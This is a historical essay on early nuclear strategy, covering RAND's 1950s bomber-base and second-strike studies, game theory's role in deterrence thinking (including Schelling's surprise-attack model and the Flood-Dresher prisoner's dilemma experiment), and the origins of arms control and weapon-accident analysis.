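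The table covers three of the plans. Each cell gives the share of the B-47s the team expected to lose on the ground (their allowance for ground losses divided by the number of planes bought) and the three-year cost beyond what the Air Force already had. The whole American defence budget was then just under $50 billion a year.

| Plan | 30 Soviet bombs aimed at SAC | 120 bombs | 240 bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
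| Fight from forward overseas bases | 30%; $28.4 billion | 54%; $42.5 billion | 70%; $59.8 billion |
| Fly from the US, refuel in the air | 1%; $36.0 billion | 14%; $41.8 billion | 38%; $59.6 billion |
| Fly from the US, refuel on the ground overseas | 3%; $18.3 billion | 24%; $22.3 billion | 40%; $30.2 billion |

Ground refuelling came out best in every case. Air refuelling lost a smaller share of its bombers but used up the budget on tankers. In the middle case, it needed 1,250 large tankers and 1,000 smaller ones to support 1,833 bombers. A B-47 system that relied on tankers to reach 5,200 nautical miles cost ten times as much as one working within the plane's own range. A ground refuelling base, by contrast, added about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a group of B-47s.

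Bases further back did worst. Bombers there still needed expensive help to reach their targets, and they gained little safety. Distance reduces the number of raids an enemy can fly, which helps greatly against ordinary bombs, but a single raid with an atomic bomb can wreck an airfield.

Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended that SAC fight from bases well inside the American radar network and use overseas bases only for refuelling. A bomber would spend two or three hours at a refuelling base near Soviet territory, at irregular times, and there would be more bases than the traffic required, so a Soviet planner would probably waste bombs on empty runways. At home, the bombers would take off automatically when the number of unidentified aircraft on the radar passed a set level. The team suggested setting that level low enough that false alarms would launch the planes two or three times a year,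 which would serve as drills. To keep a false alarm from starting an attack, they wanted SAC to separate its evacuation plan from its war plan.

RAND's analysts also considered moving the force overseas after destroying the Soviet bombers, but thought it unlikely to work. The Soviet Union could protect its bombers by the same methods, and the Americans did not know where all its airfields were.

### From cheaper bombing to deterrence

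R-266 ranked the plans by how cheaply they could destroy Soviet industry. This measured how well a force could fight a war, but a force could score well without preventing one. Two years later, in R-290, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), the team instead asked what would be left to retaliate with after the best surprise attack a sensible enemy could plan.

On that test, it mattered little who had more bombers before the war. The standard American response to a new Soviet bomber was to build more or better ones. But if the American force was large and unprotected, the Soviet Union could win, but only by striking first, so the United States "would invite his attack". Since both sides could protect their forces, the report called the possibility of protecting America's own the most important element of stability in the military situation. The idea that neither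 side should gain by striking first is called crisis stability, and the economist Thomas Schelling soon gave it a mathematical form.

One hypothetical attack the team worked through shows that bombers can survive and still be unable to retaliate. In the scenario, set in 1961, 500 Soviet heavy bombers cross the early-warning radar line in the far north. SAC has more than four hours on average before bombs fall on its bases, and the defences shoot down most of the attackers, but about 120 get through. Many American planes take off in time, but only 12 per cent are ready for combat. The rest have to find fuel, and some also need crews or repairs, while a second wave of Soviet bombers attacks the airfields that might supply them.

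RAND criticised official war games for hiding this problem. In the games, the Soviet attack usually devastated the United States and SAC still struck back. But the organisers had fixed the amount of warning in advance, and they often sent the attackers straight at the American defences to give the defences practice, whereas a real enemy would go around them.

RAND's 1956 report proposed some fifty measures, which would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. They would make it harder to launch an attack unnoticed, improve the radar warning, speed up SAC's response, and help the surviving bombers to regroup and strike. The report rejected a pre-emptive attack as a solution, partly because the American government could not make such a decision quickly and secretly. It also advised against relying on spies for warning, since their best answer to whether the Soviets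 were about to attack would be "Perhaps".

Both reports were secret. Wohlstetter put the argument before the public in a paper of November 1958, which the journal *Foreign Affairs* published in shorter form in January 1959. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* he attacked the common belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs automatically deter each other. One outdated bomb from an obsolete plane might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles, so to deter an attack a country must be able to strike back in spite of it. He listed six things a retaliatory force has to do:

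1. operate steadily in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or too many false alarms;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and get the order to the surviving forces;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission;
5. get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
6. destroy the targets even if the enemy has dispersed or sheltered them.

A force that fails at any one of these fails altogether. One can see why by following the weapons from the attack onwards. If N is the number at the start, and s, c, r, p and d are the fractions that get through steps 2 to 6, then the number that do their job is

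N × s × c × r × p × d.

Suppose that half the force survives, 80 per cent of the survivors get the order, 90 per cent of those reach enemy territory, 70 per cent get through the defences, and 80 per cent of those destroy their targets. None of these invented fractions looks disastrous, but only a fifth of the original force destroys its targets. If a surprise attack cuts survival from a half to a twentieth, that share falls to 2 per cent, and the country would need ten times as many bombers to make up for it. Brodie argued in 1946 that a modest chance of retaliation was enough to deter, but Wohlstetter's list shows how a country with a huge arsenal could lack even that.

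Not all of Wohlstetter's readers drew his conclusion. The Air Force Association's magazine, Air & Space Forces Magazine, agreed in a comment also called *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the deterrent must absorb the first blow and still strike back. But the comment said that American strength must therefore be "overwhelming", which is closer to the race for numbers that Wohlstetter was criticising. Others thought he wanted to bring the bombers home and give up the overseas bases. In the magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter replied to a General Smith that the bases were indispensable and said he had discussed only one of their uses.

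Brodie, by then at RAND, brought much of this work together for general readers in *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959). He put protecting the retaliatory force first, as he had in 1946, but he could now draw on his colleagues' studies. He also observed that a country has to keep the force ready to act at any moment, for as long as the policy lasts, yet the policy succeeds only if the force never acts. Commanders therefore can't learn from battle that it works, so they depend on calculations like RAND's.

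### Hydrogen bombs and missiles

Some of the answers in R-266 lasted only a few years. The Air Force scattered parked bombers across its overseas airfields to protect them from ordinary bombs. The team had found that parking them around the edge of the large Moroccan bases instead would roughly halve the expected damage from a 100-kiloton bomb. By 1956 the Soviet Union had tested bombs at least ten times as powerful. A one-megaton bomb could destroy unprotected bombers more than four nautical miles away, so no airfield was big enough for parking at the edge to help.

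The new Soviet bombers weakened the advice to rely on radar. RAND calculated that by 1960 the Bear, refuelled once, could fly about 12,400 nautical miles, far enough to go round the Pacific end of the early-warning line and reach SAC headquarters in Omaha by way of Mexico. Bases deep in the American interior had looked safe because an attacker from the north would meet the radar first. The team now wanted the radar network extended to the south.

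Missiles made the problem worse. The 1954 advice relied on getting the bombers into the air, and the team estimated that about 65 per cent of the planes on a typical base could take off within an hour of the order. An intercontinental missile would arrive in half that time. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) wrote in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against such a missile. The Soviet Union first flew one in 1957.

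R-290 proposed putting bombers and essential crews in strong shelters, because early missiles would be inaccurate. Engineers describe accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half the missiles land. If a warhead destroys its target at any distance up to R, and the misses scatter evenly in all directions, the chance that one missile succeeds is

P = 1 − (1/2)^((R/CEP)²).

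RAND reported an intelligence estimate that the first Soviet missiles might have a CEP (the radius within which half would land) as low as two nautical miles, but more likely five or more. If the lethal radius R is four miles for bombers in the open, a missile with a CEP of five miles has a 36 per cent chance of destroying them. If a shelter reduces R to one mile (an assumed figure), the chance drops to about 3 per cent. A missile with a CEP of two miles has a 16 per cent chance of destroying the sheltered bombers, and one with a CEP of a quarter of a mile is nearly certain to. Both superpowers had missiles with a CEP of about a quarter of a mile by the end of the 1970s, and the argument over whether a first strike could succeed began again, this time about missile silos.

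In 1959 Wohlstetter and Rowen were still asking, in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, whether large numbers of protected missiles on both sides would be enough to make deterrence stable. Second-strike capability must be rechecked whenever the weapons change, so it makes little sense to look for a single date when strategists finished understanding it.

### Did RAND exaggerate the Soviet threat?

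The main objection to these studies, that they gave the Soviet Union forces it did not have, applies much more to R-290 than to R-266. Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile in 1956 at roughly 400 bombs, close to the number RAND had assumed, and Soviet factories had built more than 800 Tu-4 bombers. But R-290 described a hypothetical attack in 1961 with 500 heavy bombers, and the Soviet Union turned out to have fewer than 200. It also had only a handful of intercontinental missiles that year, despite American alarm about a "missile gap".

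RAND defended its estimates of Soviet strength by saying that they were generally lower than those of American intelligence, and that earlier estimates had proved too low. The team had also tested much smaller attacks, starting with 56 bombers. In R-266 the recommended plan was the cheapest even when the Soviet Union aimed only 30 bombs at SAC. The choice of plan therefore did not depend on a high estimate, but the urgency did, because the forward bases lost 30 per cent of their planes with 30 bombs and 70 per cent with 240. The team also assumed the Soviets had enough skill to get nearly all their attacking bombers across the American radar line within 30 to 60 minutes of one another, after flights of thousands of miles.

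The other reply was that bases and radar lines take years to build. The team wrote in 1956 that nothing decisive could change that year, and asked for less than $60 million immediately to start the items that would take longest. This is a good argument for cheap preparation against a force the enemy may never build, but it gives less support to the claim in Wohlstetter's title that the balance was already delicate.

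Brodie never accepted that title. In his 1978 retrospect he said that governments are too afraid of enormous risks to start a nuclear war merely because a calculation favours it. R-290 had answered this kind of objection with Pearl Harbor. In November 1941 American army staff officers thought a Japanese attack improbable because it would be too dangerous for Japan. Japanese planners had debated whether the chances of success were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60. Most thought they were 40 to 60, and Japan attacked anyway. Pearl Harbor shows that a government may take a bad gamble, but Japan's leaders did not expect to lose their cities within a day if the attack failed. RAND could calculate the damage an attack would do to SAC, but not how likely a government was to order one.

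### What the Air Force changed, and how late it was

RAND briefed the Air Force widely on its results in 1953, and the Air Staff produced its own analysis of the study that September. By early 1954 the Air Force had stopped relying only on overseas bases for its medium bombers and was planning to fly some of them from home, refuelling on the way. It is hard to say how much RAND influenced this change. Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed it to the growth of the Soviet stockpile, and the Air Force already planned to use its heavy bombers in much the same way.

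Other measures took longer. In 1956 the Air Force planned to spread SAC from 29 American bases to 55 by 1962, store bombs on them, and keep a third of the force on alert. RAND thought these plans were inadequate. In October 1957 SAC began keeping some bombers ready for immediate take-off, and it reached the one-third target in 1960. It never built the bomber shelters RAND had proposed, though from 1962 the Air Force put missiles in underground silos, which served the same purpose.

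How late the analysis was depends on which danger one has in mind:

| Starting point | To the start of the study, 1951 | To the briefings, 1953 | To R-266, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 6 years | 8 years | 9 years |
| First Soviet bomb, 1949 | 2 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| Soviet heavy bombers entering service, about 1956 | 5 years early | 3 years early | 2 years early |

The starting point of 1945 is hard to defend for this study. The B-47, whose short range created the problem, did not fly until December 1947, and in 1945 nobody could have estimated the Soviet force of 1956. Starting from the arrival of Soviet heavy bombers is too generous to the study, because shorter-range Soviet planes could reach most of the overseas bases well before 1956. The Soviet Union probably had a few dozen bombs by 1952, while the Air Force was still planning to move its bombers within reach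 of those planes. For the overseas bases, the analysis was perhaps two or three years late.

The delay did less harm than it might have, because the recommended plan could, with moderate changes, use the overseas sites the Air Force had already chosen. But the Air Force had begun building its Moroccan bases in 1951, the year it asked RAND for advice and five years after Brodie warned that the retaliatory force needed protection.

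## What did game theory add?

A government's decision to order a surprise attack depends partly on what it expects the other side to do, and the same is true for the other side. Game theory, the mathematics of such choices, is older than the bomb. The Hungarian mathematician John von Neumann proved its first major theorem in 1928. He and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, while von Neumann was helping to design the atomic bomb. The best-known application of game theory to nuclear war, Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise attack, came out in 1958.

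That gap is some evidence against the view that strategists had to wait for their analytical tools. But the game theory of 1944 worked best for a kind of conflict that has little to do with deterrence.

### Games between pure enemies

Von Neumann's theorem covers zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The 1944 book takes an example from Sherlock Holmes. Holmes is on a train to Dover, where he can escape to the continent, and Professor Moriarty is following on another train to kill him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, and each man must choose where to get off without knowing the other's choice. Moriarty scores 100 if he catches Holmes, loses 50 if Holmes escapes from Dover, and scores 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while he goes on to Dover, since neither has won.

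Whichever man is predictable loses, so each should choose at random, in the right proportions. If Moriarty goes to Dover with a probability of 60 per cent, he can expect 40 whatever Holmes does. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury with a probability of 60 per cent, Moriarty can't expect more than 40. Von Neumann proved that these two figures match in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options:

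max over x of min over y of E(x, y) = min over y of max over x of E(x, y),

where x and y are the two players' (possibly random) strategies and E is what the first player can expect to win.

This suited air combat, and RAND's mathematicians studied duels as models of a fighter attacking a bomber. Two duellists walk towards each other with one bullet each, and their aim improves as they get closer. If the first fires now, he wins with probability p₁. If he waits for the second to fire, he survives with probability 1 − p₂ and can then shoot from point-blank range. He should therefore fire once p₁ + p₂ reaches 1. If both are equally good shots, that happens when each has a 50% chance of hitting.

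The duellists have no outcome that both prefer, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred peace to an all-out nuclear war. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, pointed out that threats and promises have no role in zero-sum theory, because any influence one player gains hurts the other, who can block it. Deterrence requires both sides to want to avoid the punishment. A planner who forgot this could reach the dangerous conclusion that the United States might as well attack first, since an enemy who wants whatever is worst for it will attack as soon as he can.

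Von Neumann and Morgenstern studied games with shared interests, but they mostly assumed that players could make binding agreements, which two governments with no court above them can't do. In 1950 John Nash, a graduate student at Princeton, found a way to analyse games without such agreements. He looked for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only his own. So a useful part of the mathematics came after Hiroshima, though eight years before Schelling's paper.

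### A hundred rounds at RAND

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of RAND tested Nash's idea almost at once, in an experiment that EconPort's *The Prisoner's Dilemma* dates to January 1950. Their players were Armen Alchian, an economist, and John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics division. They played the same game 100 times for these payoffs, in cents:

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
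|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | Alchian ½, Williams 1 | Alchian −1, Williams 2 |
| Alchian defects | Alchian 1, Williams −1 | Alchian 0, Williams ½ |

Alchian and Williams each earn more by defecting, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, although each would earn half a cent more if both cooperated.

Alchian and Williams both cooperated in 60 of the 100 rounds and both defected in only 14. Alchian cooperated 68 times in all and earned 40 cents, while Williams cooperated 78 times and earned 65 cents. If both had defected in every round, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. In the economist Barkley Rosser's account, reprinted by Econlib (2013), Williams, the mathematician, tried to cooperate first, Alchian was slow to follow, and cooperation broke down just before the end.

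Nash objected that the experiment was a poor test of his theory because it was one long game rather than a hundred separate ones. But one can argue for constant defection in the long game too. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players should defect then. That makes round 99 the last one that matters, so they should defect there as well, and so on back to the first round. According to the writer William Poundstone, quoted in Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Flood and Dresher hoped somebody would resolve the problem with a better theory, but nobody did.

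One pair of colleagues playing for pennies can't show how people in general behave, let alone governments. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) found that other experiments had produced little cooperation, and attributed the conflicting results mainly to differences between economists' and psychologists' methods.

Albert Tucker, Nash's supervisor, came up with the story behind the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two prisoners separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each does better by informing, but when both do, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. The story seems to describe an arms race if informing stands for building more weapons. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* concludes that game theory was "the perfect intellectual rationale for the Cold War" because it made distrust look mathematical.

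That reading depends on what each side wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player defects even if he is sure the other will cooperate. American Heritage's prisoners talk partly because each worries that the other will, which is a different problem. If each government most wants mutual restraint and builds weapons only out of fear, then restraint is also an equilibrium, and reassurance can lead them to it. Reassurance can't help in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Schelling thought surprise attack was mostly a problem of fear.

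### Commitment, chance and focal points

Schelling treated zero-sum games as one end of a range. At the other end, the players have identical interests and only need to coordinate, as Holmes and Moriarty would if they could both win a prize by getting off the train at the same station. Most international conflicts lie between the two, and Schelling thought of them as bargaining, even when the sides aren't talking.

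In bargaining, a player can gain by giving up options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller knows about it and has not already made a similar one. If both have committed to incompatible prices, they can't trade. Schelling saw the American troops in Europe as a commitment of this kind. They could not have stopped the Soviet army, but a Soviet attack would have involved the United States whether it wanted that or not.

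Hydrogen bombs made such commitments hard to believe, since carrying out the threat would mean national suicide. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of war instead of war itself. A passenger who says he will sink the boat unless his companion rows is probably bluffing, but if he starts rocking it, they might both end up in the water. Likewise, a government that sends troops into a crisis raises the chance of a war that nobody has decided on, through a false alarm, a misunderstanding or an officer's mistake. A 1 per cent risk each week adds up to nearly 10 per cent over ten weeks, and the opponent can end it by giving way. The government making the threat runs the same risk. Schelling also warned against taking comfort from a crisis that passes safely, since surviving one round of Russian roulette is no reason to think the next is safer.

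President Kennedy read a memo by Schelling along these lines in July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin. According to the essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons, its aim should be to make the Soviet leaders feel the danger, with destruction of the target incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, asked what would happen next. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, and eventually somebody would decide to launch a full first strike to gain the advantage. Schelling had explained how risk can pressure an opponent, but he had no general rule for which side would give way first.

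His third idea was about how people agree without communicating. He asked an admittedly unscientific sample of people to name heads or tails, telling them they would win only if they matched a partner, and 36 out of 42 said heads. Asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York who had the same instructions, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Each pair needed an answer that stood out to both of them, which is now called a focal point. Schelling thought that enemies keep a war limited in much the same way. Both sides can recognise a limit of "no nuclear weapons", but they could disagree about what "only small ones" allows. A small nuclear weapon might do little more damage than a large conventional one, but using it would break the most conspicuous limit available.

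### When fear of attack is enough to cause one

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) moved from the duelling theorists' question of when to fire to the question of whether to fire at all. He asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. He compared them to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Each would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

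He gave peace a value of 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack was worth h, being its victim was worth −h, and a simultaneous attack was worth 0. He also assumed a known chance that each side would attack when it shouldn't, through madness or error. With h at 0.5 and that chance at 20 per cent for each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If the chance is 80 per cent, waiting is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack and get 0, which makes this version a prisoner's dilemma. In general, a side should wait if the chance of the other attacking by mistake is below 1 − h.

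The point is easier to see in a simplified version, which is this reference's own and not Schelling's. Measure everything as a cost compared with peace. Striking first costs *a*. Being struck while waiting costs *b*, which is larger. If both sides strike at once, each pays the average. If the enemy attacks with probability *p*, then

expected cost of striking = (1 − p)a + p(a + b)/2,

expected cost of waiting = pb,

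and striking is better when

p > 2a/(a + b).

(Setting a = 1 − h and b = 1 + h turns this into Schelling's rule.) If being struck costs 100, the thresholds are:

| Cost of striking first, *a* | Strike if the chance of an enemy attack exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 80 | 89% |
| 95 | 97% |

When *a* is 20, an attacker can destroy most of the enemy's weapons before they leave the ground. A leader who sees a 40 per cent chance of attack then has a reason to strike, even though he would much prefer peace. If *a* is 95, the enemy's weapons will survive and the enemy will hit back, so the leader should wait unless he is almost sure an attack is coming.

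The value of *a* depends mainly on how well the *other* side protects its forces. If the Soviet Union hides its missiles in submarines, the American president loses his reason to strike first. Soviet leaders then have less to fear from him and less reason to strike first themselves, so *p* falls for both. This is how second-strike capability produces crisis stability. Schelling therefore suggested that Americans should hope the US Navy's search for ways to detect submarines would fail, even though he thought the Navy had to search. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

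Having more missiles can also protect a country from a first strike. Schelling imagined a country that needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and an attacker whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one. The attacker must fire about 200 missiles if the country has 200, 800 if it has 400, and 2,400 if it has 800. An arms race can therefore make a first strike harder, though Schelling warned that the example was too simple to be much of an argument for an arms race. The example also assumes one warhead per missile. If a single missile can destroy several others, an attacker with no advantage in missiles may still gain by striking first.

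The formula has a more general weakness, since nobody knows *p*. Leaders may also refuse to start a certain war to avoid a probable one, even if the averages favor it, which is close to what Brodie believed. But whatever *p* is, a higher *a* makes waiting look better. The formula also shows why threats that leave something to chance are risky. They work by raising *p*, which also makes a first strike more attractive, so they are especially dangerous when either side's forces are exposed. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* calls this an often overlooked tension in Schelling's work. He wanted to make deterrence stable, but also to let governments exploit the danger of war.

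In the basic model, fear does not build on itself. This may have surprised Schelling, who had expected each side to grow more frightened because the other was frightened. Somebody strikes if the original chance of a mistaken attack is high enough, and otherwise both sides wait.

Fear does build up once he adds an imperfect warning system. Radar operators can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. If they accept weaker evidence, they will miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms, and a false alarm may start a war. When one side becomes more worried, it makes its system more sensitive. That increases the danger to the other side, which may do the same. War becomes more likely even though both sides are acting sensibly. In one version of the model, where the two sides are equally unlikely to attack deliberately, both would be safer with no warning systems. Few governments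 would agree to that, and they would struggle to check that the other side had complied, because a system's sensitivity depends largely on the orders given to its operators.

RAND's 1954 advice to separate evacuation from attack dealt with part of this problem. Schelling added that the other side's false alarms matter too, so a country might gain by paying to improve its enemy's radar.

### Did game theory shape strategy?

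In 1960 Schelling wrote that game theory had been very helpful for formulating problems and clarifying concepts, but that its promise in international strategy was "so far unfulfilled". Twenty years later, in a new preface, he said he had been mistaken to hope that game theorists would turn to such applications, since most had stayed with the mathematics. He also recalled that a journal editor had made him remove some small payoff tables from an article on arms control in case they intimidated readers. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he worked mostly through examples, including a child who tests an order to stay out of the water by putting only his feet in. In her introduction to the 2020 edition, Anne-Marie Slaughter notes that some economists admired him for resisting formal mathematics.

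Historians disagree about game theory's wider influence. Lawrence Freedman, in *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy* (1981), treats it more as a way of framing strategic problems than as a source of solutions. Paul Erickson, in *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015), describes a collection of tools that different groups borrowed for different purposes, so it is misleading to speak of one theory shaping one policy. S. M. Amadae gives game theory a much larger role in *Prisoners of Reason* (2016). She argues that strategists came to see nuclear security as a prisoner's dilemma, and that this helped move American policy away from mutual assured destruction, in which each side relies on being able to destroy the other after any attack, and towards plans for fighting a nuclear war.

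The dates favour the more modest view. RAND's bomber studies relied on systems analysis, and the 1956 report had already identified protected forces as the key to stability, two years before Schelling's paper. Schelling later said that Wohlstetter's "Delicate Balance of Terror" had profoundly influenced him. Even the most realistic part of his own paper, on warning systems, draws heavily on economics other than game theory. In one version, each side takes the other's behaviour as given and adjusts to it, and Schelling asks whether the adjustments settle down or keep growing, as economists of his generation had learned to ask about spending and national income. The 1958 model is also a problem for Amadae's argument, because peace is the best outcome for both sides and the model becomes a prisoner's dilemma only under particular conditions. Her broader claim could still be right, because officials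 could have absorbed the prisoner's dilemma without reading Schelling closely.

Game theory did affect RAND indirectly. To apply it to real conflicts, analysts needed to know what governments valued, and mathematicians did not know how to find out. Partly for this reason, according to American Heritage, Williams persuaded RAND to set up divisions for economics and social science in the late 1940s. Brodie worked in the social science division, and the economics division produced the study of bomber bases.

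The best evidence of a direct effect is a story Schelling told about John Strachey, a former British war minister who was writing a book on disarmament. Strachey told him that until he read *The Strategy of Conflict* he had not understood that conflict and common interest could be parts of the same situation. Schelling had not realised that this needed explaining. If an experienced politician who wrote about nuclear weapons had missed it, supplying a vocabulary for it was a real contribution, although it required very little mathematics.

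The strategists' fiercest critic, Anatol Rapoport, knew the mathematics well. He was a mathematical psychologist at the University of Michigan, and Schelling had called his essay on the mathematics of war "magnificent". In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Rapoport objected that strategists put numbers on the value and probability of events that had never happened, which made guesses look like science. He thought they had also missed the main lesson of the prisoner's dilemma, which is that two people who each reason only about their own advantage can both end up ruined. He believed that planners who assume the other side is hostile and calculating, and leave out conscience, help to make it the enemy they assume it to be.

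Wohlstetter replied in "Sin and Games in America" (1964) that the critics greatly exaggerated how much strategists used game theory. That is a fair defence of the bomber studies, but it means game theory deserves less credit as well as less blame. Schelling had already given a different answer. He assumed rational behaviour because it made theory possible, and accepted that the results might be a caricature. His model also allowed for error and madness. This answers the charge that he believed leaders were calculating machines better than it answers the moral objection. Rapoport was right about the numbers, but Schelling's case for protecting both sides' forces doesn't depend on them.

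Game theorists made slow progress on the problem Rapoport cared about most. In 1980, 30 years after Williams and Alchian played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held computer tournaments of it. Rapoport entered the simplest program, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, and it won.

The delay before 1958 is harder to blame on the mathematics. The inequality for surprise attack needs only school algebra, and in 1946 Brodie was already asking when an attack would benefit the attacker. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling attributed the delay to the lack of a profession. Economists in government could draw on economists in universities, and public health officials on medical researchers, but military officers had no comparable profession to draw on. People working on deterrence had urgent problems and little time to build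 a theory, and he thought the scientific literature on it did not begin to compare with the literature on smog. Even after the theory existed, it spread slowly. In 2013, Schelling called the strategists' idea of stability sensible and simple, but said it had taken "more than a decade to become obvious".

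## When did arms control and weapon safeguards arrive?

After the Baruch plan failed, governments kept proposing disarmament for about ten years but agreed on almost nothing. Between 1958 and 1961, a small group of scholars and officials argued instead that enemies who meant to stay armed could still cooperate to make their weapons less likely to start a war. In the same years, American engineers and analysts began to address the risk, which no treaty covered, that a bomb might go off by accident or because one person chose to fire it. Most of the resulting agreements and safeguards came between 1962 and 1972, though some safeguards did not arrive until the 1990s.

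### From disarmament to arms control

In 1946 inspectors might have accounted for all the bomb material in the world. By the mid-1950s the superpowers had produced so much that a government could hide enough for a sizeable arsenal, and in May 1955 the Soviet Union admitted that inspectors might fail to detect secret manufacture. Nuclear disarmament had become hard to verify, so diplomats turned to smaller measures where each side could check the other's compliance.

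On 10 November 1958, delegations from ten countries, five from each alliance, met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attack. The Western experts wanted to discuss technical matters, such as which attack preparations an observer could see. The Soviet side wanted to discuss aerial photography and ground observers together with troop cuts and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. Neither side accepted the other's approach, and the conference ended on 18 December without a result.

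The theorists got more out of the conference than the governments did. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling later saw the conference, and a secret 1957 American report on surviving a Soviet attack, as part of his education in the idea of stability. He noticed that measures against surprise attack protect weapons and leave people exposed. A missile that can only hit cities doesn't threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, so it gives that side no reason to rush to launch. A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles does give it a reason, even if it would kill far fewer people. Earlier advocates of disarmament had wanted to abolish the most terrible weapons first, but Schelling thought some of those were the safest to keep.

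In the summer of 1960, scholars from Harvard and MIT spent weeks studying arms control, and that autumn the mathematician Donald Brennan edited an issue of the journal *Daedalus* devoted to it. In that issue, Schelling wrote about reciprocal measures to stabilise the arms balance, while the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament.

Two books followed in 1961. In *The Control of the Arms Race*, Hedley Bull, an Australian who taught in London, distinguished arms control from disarmament. Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons, while arms control means that countries together restrain their weapons policies, including what kinds of weapons they have, where they put them and how they use them. Either can happen without the other, as when a government cuts its army to save money, or when two governments agree to stop testing bombs but keep the ones they have. Bull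 doubted that arms races cause wars by themselves, and he thought that agreements about weapons could not get far ahead of agreements about politics.

Schelling wrote the other book, *Strategy and Arms Control*, with Morton Halperin. They gave arms control its standard definition, with the three aims of making war less likely, less destructive and less costly to prepare for. They believed that the weapons themselves could produce a war nobody wanted, and that both superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology". Péczeli (2024) points out in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that they saw no contradiction between arms control and deterrence, since a country could use both for the same security ends. Within weeks of Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961, copies of the book were circulating widely among his officials, many of whom had come from Cambridge,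 Massachusetts, or from RAND.

### When fewer weapons are more dangerous

Arms control rested on the claim that two enemies share an interest in removing each other's reasons to strike first. An agreement serves that interest if it makes both sides' retaliatory forces harder to destroy, whether or not it reduces the number of weapons.

In Schelling's missile example, an attacker needs about 200 missiles to cripple a force of 200, but 800 to cripple a force of 400. If both sides have 400 missiles, neither can cripple the other. A treaty that halved both arsenals could do harm, because with 200 missiles each, either side could cripple the other by striking first.

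Hidden weapons also matter more as declared arsenals shrink. Fifty concealed missiles add an eighth to an arsenal of 400 but double an arsenal of 50. Dunn had warned in 1946 that hidden weapons would give their owner a monopoly if everybody else had none.

Even so, large arsenals are not good in themselves. Smaller ones cost less, would do less damage in a war, and leave fewer weapons for somebody to mishandle. The three aims in Schelling and Halperin's definition can therefore conflict, and they offered no formula for trading one against another. Someone who shared Fromm's view could also object that a stable balance removes the pressure to get rid of the weapons. That is a real drawback, though it matters less to anyone who thinks abolition was unachievable anyway.

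A force that can survive an attack also gives its owner time to think. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, reprinted in December 1960, that survivable forces were the best insurance against wars that begin with an accident, a false alarm or mischief, because a government that has them can respond with care. But such forces do nothing to stop a bomb from exploding at its own base.

### The study of accidents

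The first atomic bombs were fairly safe in storage because the military kept the nuclear core separate from the rest of the weapon. In 1957 the United States began to deploy "sealed-pit" weapons, with the core already inside. These could be readied much faster, but each one contained everything it needed to explode. In early 1957 a military committee examined the new designs and made eighteen recommendations. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group added a standard warning to its reports that someone who knew how a warhead worked could set it off deliberately, so the main protection was the guard outside.

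RAND took up the problem in the same year. Deterrence works on a government that weighs costs and gains, so it can't prevent an accident or restrain someone who has lost his mind. The sociologist Fred Iklé led RAND's study, with the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky. Aronson examined mental breakdown and deliberate disobedience among the people who handled the bombs. Madansky examined how reassuring it was that no weapon had yet gone off by accident.

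The answer is very little, as a simple calculation shows. If the chance of a detonation in each operation is p, and the operations are independent, the chance of getting through n of them safely is

(1 − p)^n.

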